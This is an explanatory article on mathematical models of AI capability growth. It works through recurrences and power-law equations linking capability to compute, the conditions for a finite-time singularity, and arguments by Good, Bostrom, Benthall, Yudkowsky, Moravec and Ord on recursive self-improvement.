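# Modelling AI capability growth as a recurrence in current capability and compute

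## The recurrence and what its terms mean

Researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence often work with models in which the next level of AI capability depends on the present level and on the computing power available. The shorthand for this family of models is

I(t+1) = f(I_t, compute)

This equation is a recurrence, which means it computes each value from the previous one.

Interest in these models comes mainly from the possibility that AI could accelerate its own development. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. If this help is strong enough, capability could grow faster and faster even with no new chips or staff. If it is weak, capability should roughly follow the supply of chips and researchers, and a forecaster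 can predict capability from that supply.

The terms, in words:

- I, the capability index, is a single number that summarises how well an AI system performs across many tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- t counts rounds of improvement. A round may be a calendar year, or the time a company needs to build one model with the help of the last.
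- f is the rule that turns present capability and compute into the next capability. Nobody knows its true form.
- Compute is computing power: in practice, AI chips and the hours they run.

Published models use different but related forms of the recurrence above. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where f is only the gain per round and compute does not appear. Economists mostly prefer differential equations, in which capability changes continuously rather than in steps.

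### Scaling and feedback

The formula can express two separate claims. The first, scaling, is that more compute yields more capable models. The second, feedback, is that more capable models speed up the development of the next ones. A person can consistently be sure of scaling and doubt feedback.

Imagine a company that buys five times as many chips every year, trains a larger model on them each time, and forbids its researchers to use any AI. Its models keep getting better, and feedback has nothing to do with it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a model of nearly this kind:

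dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ

Here S is software efficiency, the capability a unit of compute yields relative to some base year (many papers write it A), and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ is the percentage rise in research speed from 1% more research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as S rises. The equation has no term for AI labour, so more capable AI can't speed up progress in this model. The paper acknowledges that this assumption excludes a runaway driven by software alone.

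Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the opposite case, where there is feedback but no growth in physical compute. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and only AI doing more and better research can accelerate progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put both claims into one diagram. Training compute and software efficiency each have an arrow to capability. Another arrow runs from capability back to the rate at which software improves, completing what they call the core feedback loop. Without that last arrow, capability would still rise when training compute increases.

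I_t appears on the right-hand side of the recurrence whether or not there is any feedback. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the recent rise of the ECI frontier at 14 points a year. If steady chip purchases caused all of that rise, we could still write I(t+1) = I_t + 14, where I_t is only the starting level to which the year's gain is added. There is feedback only if the gain itself changes with I_t because AI systems do some of the work that produces it.

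Cunningham and colleagues also draw a loop from software efficiency to its own rate of improvement, with no AI labour in it. Any technology has this loop, since old discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. From here on, "feedback" means only the effect that runs through AI capability.

### Three uses of compute

"Compute" in the formula covers at least three uses of chips: training models, running research experiments, and running finished models (inference). When the finished models do AI research, inference compute amounts to a workforce of AI researchers.

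Each use of compute enters the recurrence at a different point. Training compute raises capability directly. Experiment compute raises software efficiency, because experiments show which ideas work. Inference compute determines how many AI workers there are, and so how much labour feeds back into the recurrence. Ord explains that in the simplest versions, the quantity of AI labour is compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it.

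As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, final training runs account for well under half of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and final runs took 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of dollars, not of calculations performed, and they are very uncertain. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would lower its share to about 12%.

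The choice of compute measure in the formula can reverse the sign of a trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. The compute input would therefore fall if it measured each model's training compute, but nearly double if it measured research and development compute.

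There is almost no data on the compute that matters most to feedback. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much developers spend running models for their own research and found none. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects a scenario in which a leading company eventually devotes 5–10% of its compute to running AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. Tadepalli's model counts only inference compute, so it cannot be used to determine whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would stop the process.

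### Software efficiency and effective compute

Capability also grows because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues define software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. One benchmark is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

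Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to train the same model with base-year software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a curve of capability against training compute. A new technique shifts the whole curve to the left, so a developer needs less compute to reach each level of capability. The same amount of compute can then reach a level that would once have required several times as much.

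For example, training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If software efficiency triples in the same year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The fivefold figure is comparatively firm, but the tripling is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The others for frontier models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the entire process. Effective compute might therefore be growing anywhere from 12-fold to 50-fold a year, and nearly all of that range comes from differences between the software estimates.

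Multiplying the two also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more at larger amounts of compute. A technique that saves little compute on a small model may save a lot on a large one. In that case, some of what we count as software progress happened only because compute was growing, and would probably fade if compute stopped growing.

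(A warning for readers who go to the papers: Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for inference compute multiplied by efficiency, counted in researcher-equivalents. Here the term always refers to training.)

### Logarithmic scales

Quantities that grow fivefold a year soon become too large for a linear chart, so modellers plot them on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. The usual unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Fivefold annual growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.4 over two years, which is a factor of 25.

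Logarithms are convenient here because effective compute is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Chips add 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and a tripling of software efficiency adds about 0.5, for a total of roughly 1.2, which is the same fifteenfold growth as before.

Logarithms cause more trouble when the capability index is itself logarithmic. Ord's example is chess. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs have gained Elo at a roughly steady rate, which some papers describe as linear progress, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

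The choice of scale can make feedback seem to appear or vanish. If an index runs 1, 2, 4, 8 over successive rounds, each gain equals the level already reached, which looks as if capability is driving its own growth. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same index runs 0, 1, 2, 3, and every gain is the same size. The cause in both cases could be a chip order that doubles each round. We therefore cannot tell from a curve of capability against time whether feedback exists, however steep the curve is.

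The growth of effective compute does not by itself determine the growth of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that continued exponential growth in effective compute could lead to linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

### The no-feedback baseline

Any claim of feedback needs a rival to beat, and the natural rival is a world in which human researchers and purchased compute produce all the progress. The standard model of that world comes from the economist Charles Jones, who wrote it in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software it reads

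dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. Divide both sides by S, and the growth rate of software efficiency is δ × L^λ × S^(−β). With L fixed and β above zero, that rate falls as S rises. If β = 1, for instance, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount every year. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and growth from 100% to 50% to 33%.

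Steady exponential growth is still possible, but only if the staff keeps growing. The growth rate of S stays constant when L^λ and S^β grow at the same rate, which happens when S grows at λ/β times the rate of L. The same conclusion holds with experiment compute as a second input, though the algebra changes slightly.

Both inputs have grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Input growth like this could drive rapid exponential progress without any help from AI, and progress could even accelerate if hiring or chip purchases sped up.

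This is why Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs, such as people and chips, are held fixed. Companies won't stop hiring and ordering chips for the sake of a test, so in practice the test is statistical. One estimates how much progress the growth in inputs should have produced and checks whether actual progress was greater.

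The years before 2025 are a fairly clean baseline. Humans drove every step of development for most of AI's history, according to Anthropic, and Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits until February 2025. Ord lists earlier cases of AI helping to develop AI, including a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices, but these were small.

### Good's argument

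The feedback claim is much older than the systems it now describes. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and, in the words that Ord quotes, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

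In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Even if each machine can design a better one, whether an explosion follows depends on how much better each one is. If the first redesign adds one unit of capability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, every machine improves on the last forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

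Good's "unquestionably" therefore has to be replaced by a condition on f. The argument must also include compute, because somebody has to build and test each new design on real chips. In Anthropic's modern restatement, AI autonomously develops its own successor "given enough compute", which is an important condition. The recurrence does not need Good's very high threshold, however, because feedback can begin while AI does only a small part of the research.

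### What a usable model has to specify

A modeller has to decide what I measures before the recurrence can predict anything. AI researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and Ord adds that even an agreed ranking of systems would not determine what numbers to assign them. The choice can also affect whether I accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and in their model the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not.

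Most modellers take f to be a power of current capability because the algebra is easy, and that choice already determines [which patterns of growth](#) can occur.

The length of a step depends on what is being improved. In Ord's examples, it takes seconds for an AI to rewrite the software tools around itself, months to develop a better training method, and decades to develop a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. A gain of 10% per step therefore implies very different growth rates over time, depending on how long the step takes.

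Compute can be treated as an outside input or as something that I itself raises. Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed, reasoning that chip supply is unlikely to respond within the short period of a software-driven explosion. The assumption looks weaker over longer periods, because better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which are used to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as already evident within single companies, which means that the baseline's "purchased compute" is partly a product of earlier capability.

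## How the shape of f sets the pattern of growth

When rounds of improvement are short, modellers can replace the recurrence with a smooth curve. The usual choice is

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the level already reached. Doubling I multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the speed goes up by 41% if p = 0.5, doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2. (Real development comes in separate cycles, which makes the most explosive pattern below harder to reach.)

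### Solving the power law

From a starting value I₀, the solution for p = 1 is ordinary exponential growth, I(t) = I₀ × e^(kt). For every other p it is

I(t) = [I₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

With p below 1, the bracket grows steadily and capability rises as a power of time: a straight line at p = 0, a quadratic curve at p = 0.5. With p above 1, the bracket shrinks and the exponent outside it is negative, so capability goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

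t* = I₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

which is a finite-time singularity. With k = 0.5 a year and a starting value of 1, the three cases look like this:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After half a year the curves are within about 5% of each other, a gap that would be hard to see in noisy benchmark data. The doubling times differ more. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With p = 0.5, the first takes 1.66 years and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. With p = 2, the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

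If the exponent p is barely above 1, the singularity is a long way off. With the same k and starting value, it comes in year 20 if p = 1.1 and in year 200 if p = 1.01.

When f is a power law, growth that stays faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this isn't true for every f. In general, the time needed to gain a small amount of capability at level I is proportional to 1/f(I), and a singularity occurs only if the sum of these times, taken up to infinite capability, is finite. For f = I × log(I) the sum is infinite, so capability outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord's other example is an index that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, capability after t months is roughly e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite, even though the growth looks like the approach to a singularity.

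### Fixed, scheduled and self-funded compute

So far k has included compute. Taking it out gives

dI/dt = k × C^a × I^p

where a determines how much extra compute speeds up progress. The next table sets a = 1, so that doubling compute doubles the speed, and starts compute at 1.

| | Compute fixed | Compute doubles every year | Compute rises in proportion to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | quadratic growth | exponential growth, eventually fourfold a year | singularity at year 4 |
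| p = 1 | exponential growth | double-exponential growth | singularity at year 2 |
| p = 2 | singularity at year 2 | singularity at year 1.25 | singularity at year 1 |

If compute is fixed, the amount changes the pace of growth but not its pattern. Twice as many chips would bring the p = 2 singularity forward to year 1, but no number of chips would produce a singularity at p = 1. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) also finds, with a more elaborate model, that more compute or more researchers can accelerate progress without changing whether improvements amplify each other.

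In Ord's version of the fixed case, AI does all the research. Its labour is compute times software efficiency, and substituting this into the Jones equation gives efficiency an exponent of 1 + λ − β. A constant stock of chips is therefore enough for a singularity if λ is greater than β.

In the middle column, compute grows because investors buy more of it every year, whatever the models can do. At p = 0.5, this growth in compute turns quadratic capability growth into exponential growth, at a long-run rate equal to the growth rate of C^a divided by 1 − p. At p = 1, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. A chart of that case would show sharp acceleration, even though the exponent on capability is no higher than before. Neither case produces a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that, in general, capability can't become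 infinite in finite time if p is at or below 1 and the multiplier in front of capability stays finite.

Compute that responds to capability, by contrast, adds to the exponent. If C grows as I^u, the equation becomes dI/dt = k × I^(p + au). Jafari and colleagues add the responses of data and energy in the same way. A process that would slow down with fixed chips can then reach a singularity, as the first row of the table shows.

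It is hard to tell early on which of these treatments is right. In the p = 0.5 row, capability after 1.9 years is about 3.9 if compute doubles on schedule and 3.6 if compute follows capability. The second curve ends in a singularity, but it stays below the first until about year 2.5.

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives a mechanism for the third column. An AI divides its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H, and its capability is S^α × H^β. Growth is polynomial if α + β is below 1, exponential if the sum is 1, and singular if it is above 1. If both exponents are 0.6, an AI that only rewrites its software or only buys hardware gets polynomial growth, but one that does both gets a singularity.

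Hoffman's basic model assumes that the unit price of hardware doesn't depend on how much the AI buys. Jafari and colleagues include chip prices that rise with demand and installation costs that rise with the speed of construction. Compute then grows at most in proportion to the capital invested in it, and more slowly if shortages recur. This makes u smaller, but not zero.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

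The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue in less mathematical terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom calls the point when the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement the crossover. After that, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence.

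The crossover may be a long way off even for a useful tool. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's chapter summary, gives Google as an example. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, making its search engine 10% faster would save the company 0.05% of its work time, a feedback effect far too small to matter.

Hoffman considers the case where the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt ∝ I², which has a singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. More generally, recalcitrance proportional to I^m gives dI/dt ∝ I^p with p = 1 − m, so different assumptions about how recalcitrance changes with I imply different values of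 p.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low or falling around human level. One missing insight might complete an otherwise finished system, a machine that reads quickly could absorb the internet, and a project could buy more hardware. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he couldn't exclude decades.

One commenter on the summary found these sources of low recalcitrance unconvincing, because developers would probably have used up the cheap hardware and easily available text on the way to human level. Developers now train language models on much of the internet, which supports that objection. Hoffman also doubts Bostrom's footnote example of falling recalcitrance, Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. A fixed team that doubled a system's performance at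 regular intervals would face falling recalcitrance, but the chip industry kept adding people and money.

### Benthall's straight line

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replies to Bostrom by letting recalcitrance rise with intelligence. His equation is

dI/dt = (α_o × I + β_o) / (α_r × I + β_r)

The numerator is optimisation power, with α_o × I coming from the system itself and β_o from outside researchers. The denominator is recalcitrance. As I becomes large, the constant terms stop mattering and the speed tends to α_o/α_r, so growth becomes linear and there is no explosion. Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

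He describes the speed as approaching its limit from below, which is true only if α_o × β_r is greater than α_r × β_o. Otherwise the speed starts above its limit and falls towards it. In both cases, growth eventually becomes linear.

Growth does eventually become linear, but this can happen very late. Suppose there are no outside researchers, optimisation power is 0.5 × I and recalcitrance is 1 + I/100. Capability then takes 11.2 years to grow from 1 to 100, compared with 9.2 years if recalcitrance stays at 1. Growing from 100 to 1,000 takes 22.6 years instead of 4.6. Rising recalcitrance therefore has little effect on the first hundredfold gain, which could be the part that matters most to people living through it. The model alone doesn't determine whether the shift to linear growth comes at twice today's capability or a million times it.

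The result also requires recalcitrance to rise in proportion to I and compute to stay fixed. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of I, then p = 0.5 and progress keeps accelerating, though the percentage growth rate of I falls. If recalcitrance is proportional to I but compute doubles every year (the p = 0 version of the second treatment above), growth is exponential, and all of the acceleration comes from human investment.

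Benthall says the argument is not decisive, and the rest of his paper tries to show that recalcitrance is high for one essential task, prediction. He treats an intelligent system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. It can improve its accuracy only until its calculations are perfect, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the system hasn't learned from data. There is no known limit to how much better data would help, but the system has to get that data from the outside world. He concludes that self-modification alone won't produce an explosion, and leaves open how hard it is to acquire data and hardware.

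That is a good argument that software improvement has a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is close. Since 2019, after Benthall wrote, better algorithms have cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 roughly 700-fold, although people with fast-growing budgets did most of that work.

Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is also too strong. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom describes recalcitrance rising for better diets, cognitive drugs and the internet, and eventually for genetic enhancement and brain emulation. Their disagreement is about AI software. As the summary reconstructs it, Bostrom's argument works only if recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, and neither he nor Benthall had measurements of it.

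The two do agree, at least for the sake of argument, that exponential growth would amount to an explosion. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, disputes this on its blog, noting that a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. When recalcitrance is constant, p is 1, but the speed of growth still depends on k.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested cognitive work

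In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out what evidence could settle such disputes. He framed the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more or better thinking an AI gains each time it uses its thinking to improve its algorithms or get more hardware.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, only to illustrate the question. A nuclear reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor at an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same average and no reliance on late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could predict all this because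 he understood neutrons, but nobody has a comparable theory of thinking machines.

He then sketches a case for each possibility:

- In a fizzle, the factor is below 1. If a gain in performance requires exponentially more effort, work w buys an improvement of only log(w). With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the improvement is 4.61, and reinvesting it raises the figure to 4.65, where it stays.
- In a combustion, the factor is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work and growth speeds up over years.
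- In an explosion, the factor is far above 1, because an AI can improve its own "brain", which humans have never been able to do.

History supplies evidence for all of them. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to keep gaining Elo at a steady rate. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, so there is no sign that evolution needed exponentially more time for each step. Yudkowsky leans towards explosion, but he concludes from the variety of cases that no single law governs returns on thinking. He asks modellers to build the curve from its causes, such as how chess programs improve with hardware and programmers' time, instead of extending a favourite historical curve.

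The philosophical arguments for an explosion mostly omit that step. David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, bases his argument on the thesis that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If "equal" means the same number of points on a scale, capability rises by the same amount with each new machine. If it means the same percentage, capability grows exponentially from one machine to the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough support for the growth assumptions he needs.

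Burtsev's model does some of what Yudkowsky asked for. It divides the gain in research productivity from better AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones later, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. If we ignore delays and measure capability by how cheaply AI does a fixed set of research tasks, this threshold is the same as p = 1.

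Burtsev allows the ratio to change. In his main example, difficulty is 2/(1 − x), where x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach. If the gain from AI stays at 5, the ratio is 2.5 today, falls to 1 when x = 0.6 and keeps falling. The self-amplifying phase then ends by itself well before the limit, unless a new approach moves the limit outwards. So measuring p above 1 today wouldn't show that it will stay above 1.

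### Whether power and bandwidth limits rule out a singularity

Physical limits might seem to make the argument about exponents unnecessary. A data centre has a finite power supply, and every bit that a computer erases costs at least a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle. Jafari and colleagues turn such limits into a bound:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The term φ(t) is the lowest of the processing limits set by the facility's power, memory bandwidth and data connections. The capability factor Φ(I) covers everything else, mainly how much improvement a system at level I gets from a given amount of processing. The paper's theorem rules out a finite-time singularity if φ is finite and Φ grows roughly in proportion to I or more slowly.

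That second condition carries most of the weight. A cap on power is in effect the fixed-compute treatment again, and fixed compute doesn't prevent a singularity when p is 2. If each doubling of capability quadruples what the system gets from the same electricity, the bound allows infinite capability inside a single building. The limits apply to bits processed per second, while the explosion that worries people comes from doing more with each bit. The paper also proposes power caps and throttles as safety measures, and their mathematical guarantee depends on the same assumption about Φ. (A cap would still slow things down, which could be worth a lot in practice.)

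The authors want operators to test that assumption by estimating p from their own records, as the slope of the logarithm of progress speed against the logarithm of capability. Over a finite stretch of data, the result depends on where the capability scale has its zero, although the authors claim it doesn't. For example, if capability grows exponentially from a starting value of 1, then p = 1. Adding one point to every score makes the measured exponent 2 at the start, and it falls towards 1 as the scores grow. An operator could therefore raise a false alarm because of a harmless choice of zero.

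### What a singularity in a model predicts

Suppose a modeller fits a curve with p above 1 and finds a singularity two years away. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability on that date. The model must break down before then, when something the equation leaves out takes over. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that friction will bend the curve into an S-shape long before that date.

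The model can still be useful up to that point. In the p = 2 example, capability reaches 100 after 1.98 years and 1,000 after 1.998 years. If progress stopped abruptly at a ceiling, the date would be almost the same for either value, so the model could correctly predict when capability reaches the ceiling without predicting how high the ceiling is. The date is more sensitive to k and p. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from year 2 to year 2.5. When p is close to 1, a small change in p can move the date by decades. With k = 0.5, lowering p from 1.1 to 1.05 moves it from year 20 to year 40.

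Ord lists many possible ceilings on capability, only one of which is the limit of intelligence itself. The others include the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, the available training data, and flaws in the AI that began the process. A singularity in the equation therefore doesn't imply that the resulting system would be all-knowing. The speed of progress could also reach a maximum before capability does, and capability would then continue along a straight line or an ordinary exponential.

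A measure can occasionally go to infinity, but the event may be unremarkable. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. If a system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its success rate reaches 100% and that average becomes infinite. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one. The time horizon, a widely used index published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, behaves similarly. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's tests, but it could still be worse than people at learning on the job or having new ideas.

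## What changes when improvement comes in separate cycles

The smooth equations above assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to finish a better model before that model can do any research. Ord finds that this delay makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach.

A short delay in feedback matters little. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback gets louder in steps a tenth of a second apart. Listeners often can't hear the steps, and a smooth curve describes the rising volume well enough. The delay can matter more in AI development, where a cycle can last months or years.

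Take the earlier p = 2 example, dI/dt = 0.5 × I², which starts at 1 and goes to infinity at year 2. With one cycle a year, the corresponding recurrence is

I(n+1) = I(n) + 0.5 × I(n)²

With separate cycles, the index is 1, 1.5, 2.6, 6.1, 24.5 and 324 in years 0 to 5. It is only 2.6 at year 2, when the smooth curve reaches infinity. The cycle after year 5 takes it to about 53,000, which is still finite.

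Whatever the choice of f, the index stays finite at every date if all cycles have the same length, because each cycle turns one finite number into another and only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Growth can still be very fast. In the example, once the values are large, the number of digits in the index roughly doubles with every cycle, which is called double-exponential growth. If f(I) = e^I, the index grows as a tower of exponentials that gains a level each cycle.

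However, the length of the cycle matters a great deal. The next table varies only this length and keeps the underlying speed the same, so a cycle half as long adds half as much at a given level.

| Year | Smooth curve | One-year cycles | Six-month cycles | Five-week cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | infinite | 2.6 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 2.5 | – | 2.6 | 7.0 | 2,070 |
| 3 | – | 6.1 | 19 | about 10^66 |

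With five-week cycles, the index is below 10 at year 2 and above 200,000 seven months later. For people living through this growth, replacing the smooth curve with such short cycles would mainly delay it by a few months.

Companies run many projects at once, so improvements can arrive almost continuously instead of in separate rounds. Ord's result still holds, because each improvement takes time before it helps to produce another. He models this delay with a continuous-time equation, dI/dt = f(I(t − T)), in which the current growth rate depends on capability a time T earlier. If T is fixed, the growth rate during any period of length T depends only on values from the period before. Those values are finite, so the index can't reach infinity in finite time.

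### Between exponential growth and a singularity

As noted earlier, smooth models without a delay can also grow faster than any exponential and never reach infinity, but this happens only for a narrow range of f. In symbols, the time they need to reach infinity from a starting value I₀ is

t* = ∫ dI / f(I), taken from I₀ to infinity

For f = 0.5 × I², this is 2/I₀, or year 2 for a starting value of 1. (A singularity also requires f to be positive at every level on the way, because growth would otherwise stop.)

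For f = I × log(I), the integral up to a level I grows extremely slowly, like log(log(I)), but without limit. The solution is I(t) = I₀^(e^t), which is also double-exponential growth. If the index starts at 2 and we measure time in years, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. Growth is exponential if that power rises in proportion to knowledge, but leads to a singularity if it rises with the square of knowledge because both the number of computers and the power of each one increase. Moravec was surprised that such modest assumptions separated the two outcomes.

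He found functions on the boundary four years later. As Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows, dx/dt = x × (1 + log(x)) gives double-exponential growth without a singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back. Multiplying by the logarithm of that factor, suitably shifted, gives even faster growth that still has no singularity. One can keep adding such layers, and each time, raising the last factor to any power above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. The boundary is therefore roughly

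I × log(I) × log(log(I)) × …

Growth of this kind could arise if AI researchers learn a little from each other's results. In Ord's example, I is the number of AI researchers at work and each contributes in proportion to log(I), so total progress is proportional to I × log(I). The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

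A smooth process grows faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity only within a narrow range, and it would be quite a coincidence for it to land there. Growth could easily fall out of that range if researchers duplicate each other's work or good ideas run out. But in a recurrence with cycles of fixed length, any f that eventually outgrows every multiple of I produces this kind of growth.

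### Generation time and the condition for a singularity

The remaining possibility is that the cycles get shorter. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If T_n is the generation time of cycle n, the first n cycles take a total of T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but it may shrink too slowly to produce one. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, and the next eight. Only finitely many cycles therefore fit before any date. A hundred cycles take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4 years. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, the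 total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and infinitely many cycles fit into two years.

Ord's theorem states that the index has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the index grows without bound as the cycles continue.

If the cycle times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and the index is still finite after each of them. If the index has a ceiling, it can't go to infinity however many cycles there are. If the cycle times do have a finite total and the index has no ceiling, the index passes any given level after finitely many cycles. All the cycles finish within that total time, so the index passes every level by then.

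The second condition requires only that the gains from all the cycles have no finite total. Adding one point per cycle is enough, and so is adding 1/n points in cycle n. If the cycles get shorter too slowly, larger gains per cycle can't make up for it.

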